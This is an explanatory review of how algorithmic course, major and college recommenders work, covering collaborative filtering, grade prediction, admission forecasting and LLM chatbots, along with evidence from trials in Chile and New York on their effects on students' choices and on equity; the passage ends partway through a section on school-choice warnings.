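# Algorithmic recommendation of courses, majors and colleges: effects on students' choices and on equity

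## What is algorithmic guidance on courses and majors, and why might it matter for equity?

Algorithmic guidance on courses and majors is the use of software to help decide what a student studies and where. Schools, universities, education ministries and private companies provide it to students from early adolescence, when some choose a high school, to the last years of a degree. Much of it draws on earlier students' courses, grades and college admissions. Some uses forecasts of admission, and the newest kind runs on a general chatbot.

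Students want guidance because they have many options and little information about them. An eighth-grader in New York City chooses among more than 900 high-school programmes (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*). Public colleges in China offer 465 majors, and applicants there see little more than the names, because the application platform does not include even a short description of each (Qiu, 2023, *Information Inequality in Major Choices*). Families have always asked teachers, cousins and paid consultants for advice, but some have far better people to ask than others, which makes access to guidance an equity issue.

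### The tools in use

Course planners give students information about courses before they sign up. Stanford's Carta, launched in August 2016, combines 15 years of registrar's records with recent course evaluations, so students can look up a course's workload and spread of grades. More than 90 per cent of undergraduates have used it, according to Stanford Magazine's *Choosing Classes with a Little Help from Big Data*.

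Risk dashboards are tools for advisers. EAB, which sells such software to American universities, explains in *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018) that its model uses ten years of past student data to estimate how likely a current student is to stay enrolled or graduate. According to *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026), a system of this type at Georgia State University checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when a student goes off course.

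College-search software helps high-school students decide where to apply. The best-known American example is Naviance, with more than 10 million users. It gives each student a "fit score" for a college and a chart comparing the student's grades and test scores with those of earlier applicants the college admitted from the same high school. The Markup's *College Prep Software Naviance Is Selling Advertising Access to Millions of Students* (2022) describes both features.

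Other recommendations are made within centralised admissions, where each student submits one ranked list and an algorithm assigns everyone to at most one place. New York City fills its high schools this way. For the 2025–26 admissions round, Chiang and colleagues worked with the city's school system to send some eighth-graders personal lists of nearby, high-performing programmes that were very likely to admit them.

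Chatbots also offer this kind of guidance. In June 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba launched the Qwen Gaokao Application Expert, an AI agent for students who have just taken the gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. Tencent and Baidu released rival tools (Caixin Global, *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground*, 2026). Millions of families used AI for degree advice that summer, according to *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He Huifeng, 2026). The state had already launched a free service that included university recommendations (Zhao, *China unveils free information system to aid college application woes*, 2024).

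The categories already overlap. Navigate360, the EAB product that has used machine learning to score students since 2015, now also includes a chatbot-style agent that drafts course plans for them, according to EAB's *Navigate360 FAQ* (2025).

### Informing, recommending and assigning

Software informs students when it shows them facts, as Carta does with grades and workloads, and lets them sort the options themselves. Software that recommends, or a recommender, selects or ranks options for a particular student. Software assigns when it places a student in a course or school the student did not pick.

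Advanced high-school courses show why it matters whether a school recommends a course or assigns it. Since 2018, at least eight American states have passed automatic-enrolment policies, which place students who score above a threshold in the harder class unless a parent objects. Austin, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of An Automatic Notification Tool*, built a tool that screened ninth-graders in much the same way but only sent those who qualified a notice in the online course planner, with up to two examples of advanced courses at their school. Both approaches can identify the same student, but if she does nothing, automatic enrolment puts her in the advanced class, while the notice leaves her where she was.

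Information can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation. If an admissions website shows a student that she has a 2 per cent chance of getting into the only programme on her list, that is a fact, but she has good reason to take it as advice.

### Steering

In research and criticism of these tools, steering means a change that a recommendation causes in students' choices, whether or not the change serves them. Although the word sounds like an accusation, steering is not necessarily bad, because a recommender that steers nobody is useless and some students would otherwise make a mistake.

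The best measurements of such mistakes come from Chile. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, surveyed applicants to the country's centralised university system about which programmes they wanted and how likely they thought they were to get in. Close to 40 per cent left their favourite programme off their list, and about 28 per cent left off programmes that they would have preferred to having no place at all. Most of these omissions made no difference because the student had no real chance of admission. But 11 per cent of the first group, or roughly four in every hundred applicants, did have a chance at their favourite, and at least 4 per cent of the second group would have done better with a longer list. The main cause was mistaken beliefs about the chances of admission. Applicants who underestimated their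 chances left off their favourite programme, and those who overestimated them didn't add a safe one. These errors were larger among students from public schools and students with lower test scores.

The same power can do harm. Dutta, who favours far more use of prediction in universities, warns that software that quietly nudged first-generation or minority students out of engineering would be "algorithmic tracking with a friendlier interface". Steering is good or bad depending on what the student would have done without it and how that would have turned out, and logs of clicks on recommendations don't record either.

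### What students choose when they have nobody to ask

These tools could improve equity if students whose families know little about higher education have the most to gain from cheap advice. Qiu provides some of the best evidence for that premise, though not evidence that the software works. Chinese students choose a major when they apply to college, and all have studied the same nine core subjects in high school. Qiu called a major "familiar" if its name overlaps with one of those subjects, as mathematics, history and biotechnology do, and "unfamiliar" otherwise, as with finance or computer science. The study used the ranked lists that applicants to public colleges in Ningxia, a fairly poor north-western province, submitted between 2014 and 2018.

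Rural students were 3.16 percentage points more likely than urban students to fill a given position on the list with a familiar major, holding exam performance, demographic characteristics, tuition and programme selectivity constant. The average was 14.6 per cent, so the gap is about a fifth of the average. Rural household registration serves here as a reasonable proxy for low income, because in a national survey of college students that Qiu also used, the average urban student's household earned 83 per cent more than the average rural student's.

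Graduates of familiar majors also earned 18.7 per cent less on average, and about 5 per cent less when Qiu compared similar students at similar colleges.

Qiu doubts that rural students simply like history more, partly because poorer students in familiar majors were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan a change of field for graduate school, a pattern that did not appear among better-off students. A survey experiment with 677 pupils at one high school in Chongqing also supports this doubt. In the control group, 42 per cent of pupils without a graduate parent were more confident judging their interest in a familiar major than in a related unfamiliar one, while 21 per cent were more confident about the unfamiliar one. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant among the children of graduates. Qiu told a random half of the pupils, in one extra sentence, which school subject each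 major was close to (mathematics for statistics, for example), and this narrowed the gap, mostly among pupils without a graduate parent. The result is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show whether pupils went on to apply for majors such as statistics. Its main outcomes, listed in Qiu's registration, *Information Inequality in College Major Choices* (2022), were beliefs about fit and confidence in those beliefs.

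In Qiu's model of major choice, the predicted income difference between rural and urban graduates is only 1.4 per cent. Closing the information gap would remove 70 per cent of that difference, but some urban students would lose out because the number of seats is fixed.

### When the advice comes from past choices

Because rural applicants in those same Ningxia lists favour mathematics and history, a recommender trained on the lists to suggest the majors that similar students have picked would suggest those subjects to the next rural applicant. This could be an excellent prediction of her choice, but it would also reinforce a habit that better information might have broken. Deleting the rural label would not necessarily help, because her county and school carry much the same information. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, make this point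 about race in American data. They warn that using biased predictions to recommend courses or majors could sort students into easier tracks along racial lines.

So the hopes and the worries about equity can both be right, about different software. Much depends on whether a system is meant to predict what a student will pick or where she would do well, and on whose records it uses.

### Three kinds of equity gap

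People who disagree about whether such a tool is fair are often talking about different gaps between groups. Groups can differ in what students or their advisers are shown, in how accurate the predictions are, and in outcomes (admissions, grades, degrees and earnings).

Chiang and colleagues sent their lists only to applicants from middle schools that had historically sent few pupils to high-performing programmes, deliberately giving students unequal information in the hope of narrowing a gap in outcomes. Identical advice for everyone, by contrast, would widen the gap in outcomes if richer families were quicker to act on it.

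Accuracy needs a little more machinery, because a forecast of whether a student will graduate can go wrong in two ways. It can predict success for a student who then doesn't finish. Statisticians call this a false positive or false alarm, an awkward name here since the "alarm" is good news. Or it can predict failure for a student who goes on to graduate, which is a false negative, or missed success. (The statisticians' labels swap over when the software looks for dropouts instead of graduates, as many risk scores do, so it is worth checking which error a given author means.)

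Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, measured both errors. They used a nationally representative survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, limited to those who attended a four-year college. They trained standard models on 27 commonly used facts about each student, such as grades, family background and type of high school, and tested them on students left out of the training data. The table shows the results for one common type of model, the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

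| Group | Earned a degree | Model predicted a degree | Missed success (share of graduates) | False alarm (share of non-graduates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

All three gaps are visible here. White students graduated more often than Hispanic students by about 8 percentage points, but the model predicted a gap of 23 points, nearly three times as large, and an adviser would see the predicted gap. The model was also more likely to wrongly predict that Hispanic and Black students would not graduate, and that White and Asian students would. The researchers built these models themselves from an old survey, so a commercial product could do better or worse.

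Which error matters more depends on how a college uses the forecast. If the college uses it to recommend majors, wrongly predicting failure steers a student away from a major they would have succeeded in. If the college uses it to allocate tutoring, the same error wastes some money on a student who didn't need it. Wrongly predicting success is then the more serious error, because a struggling student gets no help. Gándara and Anahideh point out that the students overlooked for tutoring would more often be White or Asian.

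### How to tell whether a tool changed anything

Comparing students who used a tool with those who didn't is usually a poor way to judge it. For example, Purdue University's Course Signals system, which began in 2007, put a red, yellow or green light on students' course pages. Purdue reported better retention among students who had taken more courses with the lights. Critics replied, as Dutta recounts, that students who drop out after one term have no chance to take many such courses, so those who had taken many were bound to be the ones who had stayed. Differences in motivation distort the comparison in a similar way, since students who open a planning tool in August are probably more motivated than those who don't.

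A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool by chance. With enough people, the two groups start out alike in motivation, money and everything else, so the tool accounts for any later difference between them. The trial of the New York lists had 444 applicants in the treatment group and 822 in the control group. Of those who received a list, 16.4 per cent applied to a programme on it. In the control group, 10.5 per cent applied, without any prompting, to a programme that the researchers would have recommended. The list therefore raised the share by about 6 percentage points.

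That figure is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares all the students the researchers sent a list to with all those they didn't, including students who never opened the message. Excluding them would bring back the problem of self-selection, because students choose whether to open the message and nobody knows which students in the control group would have done so. If 30 per cent of students open a message and it changes the choice of one opener in five, the intention-to-treat effect is 6 percentage points, while the effect on openers is 20. The intention-to-treat effect is more useful to a school system deciding whether to send the message.

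When researchers cannot withhold a tool from anyone, they can randomly choose whom to encourage to use it, which is called an encouragement design. In 2023, Chile's education ministry gave every applicant personalised estimates of their admission chances, and Larroucau and colleagues sent WhatsApp messages urging a randomly chosen group to look at them. Researchers can then estimate the effect on applicants who looked only because of the message, provided the message did not affect their choices in any other way.

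Effects on equity are harder to measure than average effects. An average effect can hide a gain for one group and a loss for another, and a trial just large enough to detect the average effect will usually miss the difference between the groups. Detecting a difference between two equal-sized groups that is as large as the average effect takes about four times as many students.

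## How does a system arrive at a recommendation?

Most guidance software uses one or more of four methods: recommending what similar students did next, predicting grades, forecasting admission, and having an LLM write the advice. The methods need different data and their designers optimise them for different things, which explains a good deal about the advice they give.

### What similar students took next

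A university can build a recommender from the enrolment records it already has. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind "customers also bought" lists in online shops, finds the past students whose course records most resemble the current student's and suggests the courses they went on to take. A sequence model also uses the order in which students took their courses to estimate how likely each remaining course is to come next. Both methods produce a ranked list, and designers tune the system to rank the courses that past students took as high as possible.

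Morsy and Karypis (2019), in *Will this Course Increase or Decrease Your GPA?*, describe a typical model, Course2vec. It represents each course by two short lists of numbers, one for when the course comes earlier in a student's record and one for when it comes later. To advise a student, the software builds a profile by averaging the "earlier" lists of all the courses she has taken. For each course on offer, it multiplies the profile by the course's "later" list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then ranks the courses from highest total to lowest. Training adjusts the numbers until the courses that students took next get high totals.

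A service at the University of California, Berkeley, used similar data. According to *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (2018), it gave each student ten suggestions based on her course history and past students' enrolments, and it listed alternatives to any course she searched for. It chose these alternatives using enrolment data, not course descriptions, so two courses could count as similar either because students often took them together or because they took one in place of the other.

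Enrolment records do not show why a student chose a course. *Skill-based Explanations for Serendipitous Course Recommendation* (2025) cites surveys in which students' reasons include interest, grades, career plans, social aspects and the course's popularity.

### How a small difference becomes a large one

Suppose 100 men and 100 women took the same introductory course and earned the same grades. (The numbers are invented.) The next term, each student chose one of three courses.

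| Past students | Computing | Genetics | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 women | 20 | 45 | 35 |

In a hypothetical group of past students, 40% of the men and 20% of the women chose computing, a gap of 20 percentage points. Computing was the most common choice among the men, and genetics was the most common among the women. If software recommends to each new student the most common past choice for their gender, it recommends computing to every man and genetics to every woman, so the gap in computing recommendations is 100 points.

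Few universities would feed gender into such a system, so this hypothetical example matches students on an earlier elective instead. In it, 80 of the men and 20 of the women took physics, and everyone else took psychology. For simplicity, the elective made no difference to the next choice among students of the same gender.

| Past students | Computing | Genetics | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who took physics | 36 | 33 | 31 |
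| 100 who took psychology | 24 | 42 | 34 |

The software now recommends computing to physics students and genetics to psychology students. Although it was not given students' gender, it recommends computing to 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. This 60-point gap is three times the gap in past choices.

Most of the damage comes from recommending only the top course. Among physics students, computing leads genetics by 36 to 33, so the software recommends computing to all of them. If it instead recommended courses in proportion to past choices, it would recommend computing to about 34 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women, a smaller gap than in the records.

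The effect of the recommendation gap on enrolment depends on how many students follow the advice. If a fifth of them do and the rest choose as before, 48 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women take computing, which widens the enrolment gap from 20 points to 28. The next version of the software will learn from these enrolment records.

### Re-ranking for variety or for success

A real tool usually shows several courses, which softens the effect, and its designers can reorder the list before anyone sees it. In *What Course Should I Enroll In Next?*, Tolomei, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models on academic records from a European university's student portal, with exam grades as an extra signal. They then re-ranked the output in two ways, one to make the list more diverse and the other to give more weight to the paths of successful students.

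Suppose the tool shows each of the invented students above two courses. Without re-ranking, psychology students see genetics and ecology, and physics students see computing and genetics. A simple diversity rule might halve the score of a second course from the same department. For psychology students, ecology then drops from 34 to 17 while computing stays at 24, so their list becomes genetics and computing. The physics students' list does not change. Computing is now on everyone's list, where before it was on the lists of 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. But it still comes first for most of the men and second for most of the women, so students who look only at the first course get the same lopsided advice as before.

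The diversity rule also makes the predictions less accurate. The original two-course list included the course taken for 76 of the 100 past psychology students, but the new list includes it for only 66.

A system that re-ranks courses by success needs a definition of success, such as a grade at least as high as the student's average so far. Suppose 21 of the 24 psychology students who took computing met that standard, compared with 20 of the 42 who took genetics and 15 of the 34 who took ecology. If the software counts only the successes, computing moves to first place. But those 24 students chose computing, often against the habits of their friends, and may have been unusually keen on it, so others might not do as well. If only 5 of them had done well, perhaps because the teaching assumed things they had never learned, the rule would have pushed computing even further down the list. Because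 the rule promotes whatever has worked for similar students, it can demote a course that failed them through the university's own fault.

Wagner, Merceron and colleagues (2024), in *A Course Recommender System Built on Success to Support Students at Risk*, tested limiting which past students a recommender draws on, using records from 1,366 students in three bachelor's programmes at a German university. For each student, they found the five past students with the most similar grades and recommended every course that most of those five had passed in the following semester. One version chose the five from all past students, while others chose only from graduates or only from students who had passed a minimum number of courses that semester.

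Restricting the neighbours to graduates mattered most for students who later dropped out. In the computing and media programme, second-semester dropouts typically enrolled in three more courses than the unrestricted version recommended. The restricted version typically recommended one course fewer than they had enrolled in and two more than they had passed. For students who went on to graduate, the lists were about as long as their actual course loads and contained mostly the same courses.

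Wagner and colleagues then put the recommended courses into a model that predicts dropping out. In the same programme and semester, the share of the 67 actual dropouts whom the model predicted would drop out fell by 15 percentage points. But the calculation assumes that students pass every recommended course, and passing courses is much of what struggling students need help with. In print and media technology, a smaller programme with many electives, the same exercise raised the predicted risk of dropping out for students who had graduated.

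### Predicting grades

Grade prediction systems estimate the grade a student would get in each course on offer, using her grades so far and those of earlier students. Designers train these systems to minimize the errors in their estimates. Risk scores use much the same methods to forecast failure.

One method that Morsy and Karypis use gives each course a list of the knowledge it provides and another of the knowledge it requires. A student's knowledge is the sum of what her past courses provided, weighted by her grades in them. Her predicted grade in a new course depends on how well that sum matches what the course requires. The software learns both lists, as numbers, from past grades, so nobody has to write them by hand. More recent work also uses course descriptions. In *A Holistic Recommendation System for Higher Education Academic Activities*, da Silva and Ferreira predict grades from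 these descriptions and extend the approach to research projects and extracurricular activities.

The course with the best predicted grade may be useless for the degree, so grade-aware recommendation considers both the expected grade and the course's usefulness for the degree. Morsy and Karypis used 16 years of data from 23 majors at the University of Minnesota, where more than a tenth of grades were at least a full letter below the student's previous average. They called a course "good" for a student if the grade matched or beat that average, and "bad" otherwise. The simplest grade-aware score is the number of similar students for whom the course was good minus the number for whom it was bad. Among the psychology students in the example, computing scores 21 − 3 = 18 and genetics scores 20 − 22 = −2.

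The researchers also tried this on a model that compresses a table of which courses students took before which others. Trained on the good cases alone, the model listed 47 per cent of the good courses that students went on to take and 37 per cent of the bad ones. Subtracting the bad cases in training lowered those figures to 40 and 21 per cent.

Another version multiplies the two scores, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

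score = (predicted grade)^α × (enrolment score)^(1−α)

Suppose one course has a grade score of 0.9 and an enrolment score of 0.4, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. When α, the weight on the grade score, is 0.5, the second course ranks slightly higher, at 0.63 to 0.60. When α is 0.7, the first ranks well ahead, at 0.71 to 0.58. Students never see α, but it determines whether the system recommends the course that similar students usually take or the one with the better expected grade.

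Software that optimises for grades may send everybody to easy courses. Morsy and Karypis checked for this and report that their methods are not prone to it. A harder problem is that the data only contain grades from students who took the course. If predicted grades are too low for some group, ranking courses by them will remove demanding courses from that group's recommendations. Gándara and colleagues found this kind of error in predictions of who would earn a degree, which were too low for Black and Hispanic students.

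### Forecasting admission

In centralised admissions, an applicant's chances depend on who else applies and how the algorithm assigns seats. The usual algorithm is deferred acceptance, and Chile uses a variant of it. Larroucau and colleagues explain that each Chilean programme weights exam scores and school grades in its own way, so the same student has a different score at each one. The example below has three invented students and two programmes with one seat each.

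| Student | Ranked list | Score at nursing | Score at law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | nursing, law | 700 | 640 |
| Ben | nursing, law | 650 | 690 |
| Carla | law, nursing | 720 | 660 |

The algorithm works through the lists in rounds:

1. Ana and Ben apply to nursing, and Carla applies to law. Ana outscores Ben and holds the nursing seat for now. Carla holds the law seat.
2. Ben moves on to law, where he outscores Carla and takes her seat.
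3. Carla moves on to nursing, where she outscores Ana and takes hers.
4. Ana moves on to law, fails to beat Ben, and has reached the end of her list.

Carla ends up in nursing, Ben in law and Ana nowhere. Acceptance is "deferred" because every seat stays provisional until the last round. A programme's cutoff is the lowest score among the students it admits, here 720 for nursing and 690 for law. Ana beat Ben at nursing but still lost her place because of him. He displaced Carla from law, and Carla then displaced Ana from nursing, so an applicant can't work out her chances from her own score alone.

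A forecast therefore simulates the whole process many times. It uses past applicants' scores and lists, the number of seats, and the student's own scores. In each run, the software draws competitors at random from the past applicants, some of them more than once, applies deferred acceptance, and records whether the student got in. Her estimated admission probability is the share of runs in which she got in.

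If Ben and Carla are the only past applicants, there are four equally likely ways to draw two rivals for Ana, since the same applicant can be drawn twice. If both rivals are copies of Ben, Ana gets nursing. In the two draws with one Ben and one Carla, she gets nothing, as above. If both are copies of Carla, one wins the law seat by lot and the other takes the nursing seat, so Ana again gets nothing. Her chance of nursing is therefore one in four. Chile, however, admits everyone tied for the last seat, so there both Carlas would get into law, Ana would get nursing in that draw, and her chance would be one in two.

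With thousands of applicants, one more barely moves the cutoffs, so as a shortcut the software can store the cutoffs from each simulated run and check any student's score against them.

Designers want forecasts to be accurate, so that about 30 per cent of the students told they have a 30 per cent chance get in. According to Larroucau and colleagues, an applicant who wanted to match this unaided would need her own score at each programme, the spread of everyone else's scores, a good guess at how others will apply, and an understanding of the algorithm. Software can supply all of this if this year's applicants resemble last year's. But in 2023 Chile introduced a new entrance exam and let applicants list up to twenty programmes instead of ten, which made the previous year's lists a poorer guide.

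Students also need to know their chance of getting into at least one programme on their list. Larroucau and colleagues calculate this by multiplying the chances of rejection and subtracting the result from one. If a student has a 30 per cent chance at one programme and 50 per cent at another, her chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent. This is exact only if rejection by one programme doesn't change the chance of rejection by the other. If a strong year raises both cutoffs together, the true figure could be as low as 50 per cent, so the calculation may overstate the chances of a student who lists similar programmes.

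A forecast is not enough to produce advice, because a 95 per cent chance of admission is worth little if the student does not want the programme. In the model that Larroucau and colleagues use, the best list maximises the total of each programme's value to the student times her chance of ending up there, minus the cost of applying. The forecast provides the chances. The values can come from the student or from the designers, as in New York, where Chiang and colleagues looked for programmes that were nearby and high-performing. Chilean applicants who saw their forecasts revised their lists.

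### Asking an LLM

A student gives a chatbot a prompt, which may include grades, interests, a budget and worries about their parents' opinion, and it replies in text. Developers first train the large language model (LLM) behind it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, and then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. Neither stage rewards the model based on whether students got a place or finished a degree. An LLM can produce a ranked list of universities, with reasons for each, without any record of how similar students fared.

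Any LLM can easily look well informed by matching topic words, for example by suggesting medicine and pharmacy to a student who mentions biology and chemistry. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (Jdidou, 2026) gave small open LLMs a learner's ten most recent activities on a teaching platform, with results, and had them rank 20 candidates for the next one. On data from a mathematics tutoring system, the smallest model ranked the right activity first in 60 per cent of cases when the other 19 were random. A simple program that only counted the words each candidate's name shared with the last activity's name scored 59 per cent. When the other candidates were also plausible next steps, the LLM's score fell to under 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for guessing. Models up to fourteen times larger did no better overall. Today's commercial chatbots are far larger than any of these, so their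 scores could be quite different.

A company can connect an LLM chatbot to admissions data or to software that runs the simulations above. The quality of the chatbot's numbers then depends on the method that produces them. A student may have trouble telling from the answer whether her chatbot has such a connection.

### Why accuracy is the wrong test

Developers usually test recommenders offline, using old records and giving no one advice. They hide the last course in each student's record, have the software guess it, and count the correct guesses. A high score shows that the software can predict what students do without its advice. But recommending a course that a student would have taken anyway changes nothing, and recommending a different course that would have suited her better counts as an error. For example, a recommender would lose points for suggesting the favourite programmes that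 many Chilean applicants leave off their lists.

The score can also rise because students follow the software's recommendations. In the example with electives, the top recommendation matches the choices of 39 per cent of past students. Once a fifth of students follow the recommendations, it matches 51 per cent, even though the advice is no better.

Much of a recommender's accuracy may have little to do with the individual student. Jdidou compared ten personalised recommenders with predictors that use only a learner's last activity, on eight public datasets from tutoring systems, learning apps and an online course. The impersonal predictors reached between 81 and 100 per cent of the best accuracy, with a median of 95, largely because teachers and platforms decide what comes next. Students have more freedom in choosing courses than in these exercises and quizzes, but degree requirements still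 limit their options. Morsy and Karypis note that, for this reason, ranking courses by their popularity among students of the same major and year had been one of the best methods in earlier research.

Jdidou also compared accuracy with usefulness in a simulation. Each of the 3,000 simulated learners had three weak units in a course, and one recommender suggested exactly the activities from those units that the learner had not yet done. When the platform decided three-quarters of the learners' steps, this ideal recommender ranked seventh of eleven for accuracy. The two most accurate methods imitated the platform, and only about 40 per cent of their suggestions were useful. Accuracy and usefulness were closely related when learners chose every step themselves and chose to work on their weak units, but such learners have little use for a recommender.

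Jdidou's partial remedy is to give more weight to steps that the usual path does not explain. With this weighting, the ideal recommender moved up to second place, and personalised methods beat the impersonal ones on seven of the eight real datasets. This is a better test of whether software has learned anything about the student, but the records still cannot show whether she would gain from following its advice, because they contain only the path each student took. Xu and van der Schaar (2015) observe in *Personalized Course Sequence Recommendations* that students attend college only once, so nobody can try different course sequences on the same person.

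Tolomei and colleagues tested their methods on past records and in online experiments, but the success they report from both is that their best method predicts relevant course choices, not that it improves students' outcomes. Research on career recommendation has the same gap. Trujillo, Pozo and Suntaxi, in *Artificial intelligence in education*, reviewed 38 machine-learning studies and found that researchers typically judged their systems by predictive accuracy. Few studies had the long-term data needed to see what became of the students.

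## Do personalised recommendations change where students apply and enrol?

Centralised admissions let researchers test whether advice changes what students do, which tests on old records cannot show. Because everyone applies through one website, researchers can show different information to randomly chosen applicants and then track each one's list of choices, the place they get and whether they enrol. Education authorities in several countries have allowed such experiments, with results ranging from useful gains to no effect.

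### How an application list goes wrong

Advice can only help someone who would otherwise have made a mistake. Larroucau and colleagues, whose surveys found that many Chilean applicants left programmes they wanted off their lists, sort application mistakes by cause. Applicants may misjudge their chances of admission, be wrong about a programme's features, such as its cost or its graduates' earnings, not know that a suitable programme exists, or misunderstand how the system uses their lists to assign places.

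Applicants who left out their favourite option did so mainly because they misjudged their chances of getting in. Others list their favourite but rank it below something they like less, perhaps to avoid wasting the top spot. Under deferred acceptance, ranking the favourite first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at her second choice, because if her first choice rejects her, she competes for the second on the same terms as everyone else. Of the surveyed applicants who ranked their favourite too low, 22 per cent had a real chance of getting into it.

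A forecast can help applicants who misjudge their chances, but those who have never heard of the right programme need a recommendation. The surveys suggested that many applicants might need one. When asked about a programme popular with others who shared their first choice, close to 45 per cent said they knew nothing about its graduates' earnings.

### Forecasts against suggested majors

Larroucau and colleagues tested forecasts and recommendations separately during Chile's 2022 college admissions. The application window lasted five days. On the third day, the education ministry emailed everyone who had already applied a link to a personal website built around the list they had submitted. Applicants could then revise that list as often as they liked until the deadline. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to one of four versions of the site:

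1. Basic facts about each listed programme, such as its length, its tuition fee and the financial aid available.
2. The same facts, plus the scores of the first and last students each programme had admitted in the two previous years, next to the applicant's own score.
3. All of that, plus alerts based on a forecast. A red alert marked any programme where the applicant's chance was below 1 per cent. Applicants whose chance of getting any place was below 99 per cent saw advice to add safer programmes, and those almost certain of their first choice saw a suggestion to aim higher.
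4. The basic facts, plus four recommended majors with their past cutoffs, employment rates and average pay.

Only 28.5 per cent of applicants opened the site, and the main analysis covers 29,905 of those who did. Excluding people who never opened a message usually brings back self-selection, but it is reasonable here because every group received a link, the groups opened it at the same rate, and nobody could see which version they had before opening it. Among applicants who never opened it, results did not differ between the groups. The findings apply only to the kind of person who opens such an email. Those who did were more often women and had slightly better scores, but low-income applicants opened it about as often as others.

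The table combines the first and fourth groups in one column, since neither saw anything about their chances.

| Outcome among applicants who opened the site | Nothing about chances | Past scores | Past scores and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their list | 13.5% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Gained a place (of those whose first list would have won none) | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Got a programme they ranked higher (of those whose first list would have won a place) | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
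| Gained or improved a place and were still in that programme two years later | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

The alerts raised the share who gained a place by 44 per cent and the share who moved up their list by 20 per cent. These headline figures describe changes in small numbers. About 6,300 of the applicants who opened the site would have had no place on their first list, and roughly a quarter of them saw the alerts, so the 44 per cent amounts to some 19 extra students. After a correction for the number of comparisons, gaps as large as these two would turn up about one time in ten even if the alerts did nothing.

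The evidence on persistence is firmer, with a corresponding figure of about one in a hundred. The alerts raised the measure in the last row of the table by 34 per cent. That measure counts only people whose result had improved, so the alerts did not necessarily make students in general a third more likely to stay on their course.

Seeing past scores alone led as many applicants to change their lists as the alerts did, but the changes made by applicants who saw only past scores did not clearly improve their results. An applicant who sees that last year's cutoff was above her score learns that there is a problem, while the alerts also included advice on what to do about it.

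Applicants who were shown recommended majors did not differ detectably on any outcome from those who saw only basic facts. But the recommender was weak, partly because the ministry had ruled out recommending particular programmes, so as not to favour any university. Two of the four suggestions were the majors that appeared most often on the applicant's own list. The other two were mostly high-paying majors. For applicants with lower scores, one of these came from professional institutes and technical training centres, which are outside the centralised system, so the outcomes in the table would not show whether anyone followed that suggestion. The trial is therefore only weak evidence against recommendations, though it is good evidence for forecasts with alerts.

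### The national version

The ministry gave the site to all early applicants in 2023. That year's new exam was scored from 100 to 1000 instead of 210 to 850, so applicants could not use the previous year's cutoffs. The new site therefore showed provisional cutoffs calculated from the applications received so far. Applicants could also search for the provisional cutoff, tuition and length of any programme in the system, including those they had not listed.

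Because no untreated group was left, the researchers relied on the encouragement design. Among applicants who received no WhatsApp message, 52 per cent opened their site, and the message raised this to 70 per cent. The estimates apply to applicants who opened the site because of the message. For those on course to get no place, opening the site raised the chance of getting one by 3.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6.0 per cent among applicants who got no message. For those already on course to get a place, it raised the chance of a higher-ranked one by 3.6 points, compared with 6.8 per cent. Larroucau and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling applicants' chances, but relative to these averages the increases are 58 and 54 per cent.

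The message itself had a much smaller effect. It led about 18 in 100 applicants to open the site, and their gain of 3.5 points averages out to about 0.6 of a point across everyone who received the message. A reminder a few days before a deadline might also make some applicants rethink their lists without opening the site, which would inflate the 3.5-point estimate.

The effects were larger than in 2022. The researchers suggest this was because the new exam had left applicants more uncertain, the site covered every programme, and the WhatsApp message reached applicants who had lower school grades and more often came from public schools. The rollout doesn't show how much each of these mattered. It also doesn't show the separate effects of the forecasts and the search engine, because everybody had both. Applicants who used the search engine did much better than those who didn't, but they may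 have been more motivated.

Larroucau and colleagues used the earnings of earlier graduates to predict the effect on income. They estimate that opening the site raised expected income thirteen years after high school by about $87 a year on average. The system cost between $20,000 and $50,000 to build and almost nothing per applicant, so even a gain that small would repay the cost many times over.

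The researchers disclose interests in the outcome. Larroucau and Rios had earlier worked with the ministry on the design of the assignment process. A third author, Christopher Neilson, founded and runs ConsiliumBots, an organisation with current ministry contracts for school assignment. Random assignment protects the comparisons from bias, but the researchers still choose which results go in the abstract. Neilson is also an author of the studies of school choice in Chile, New Haven, Peru and Ecuador described below, which ConsiliumBots helped to run. Trials by people with no stake in such systems would be valuable.

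### Warning parents that their list is risky

Parents make the same mistake when choosing schools. In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) assume that looking for schools is hard work. Parents have to read, phone and visit, so they stop once they think a school on their list will take their child. If they are too optimistic, they stop too soon.

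A survey of 48,929 applicants to Chile's national school system fits this account. Only 17 per cent said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well. Applicants who did not list more schools most often said they were confident of getting into one already listed. Those with some risk of ending up without a school overestimated their chances of getting a place by 32 percentage points on average, and those with almost no chance thought it was close to 70 per cent.

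Chile's platform forecast each applicant's risk of not getting a place and showed a pop-up warning to anyone whose risk was 30 per cent or more. Text messages followed. The researchers compared families just above that line with families just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Families at 31 and 29 per cent are alike in nearly every way except that only the first saw the warning, so the warning probably caused any sudden jump in behaviour at the line.

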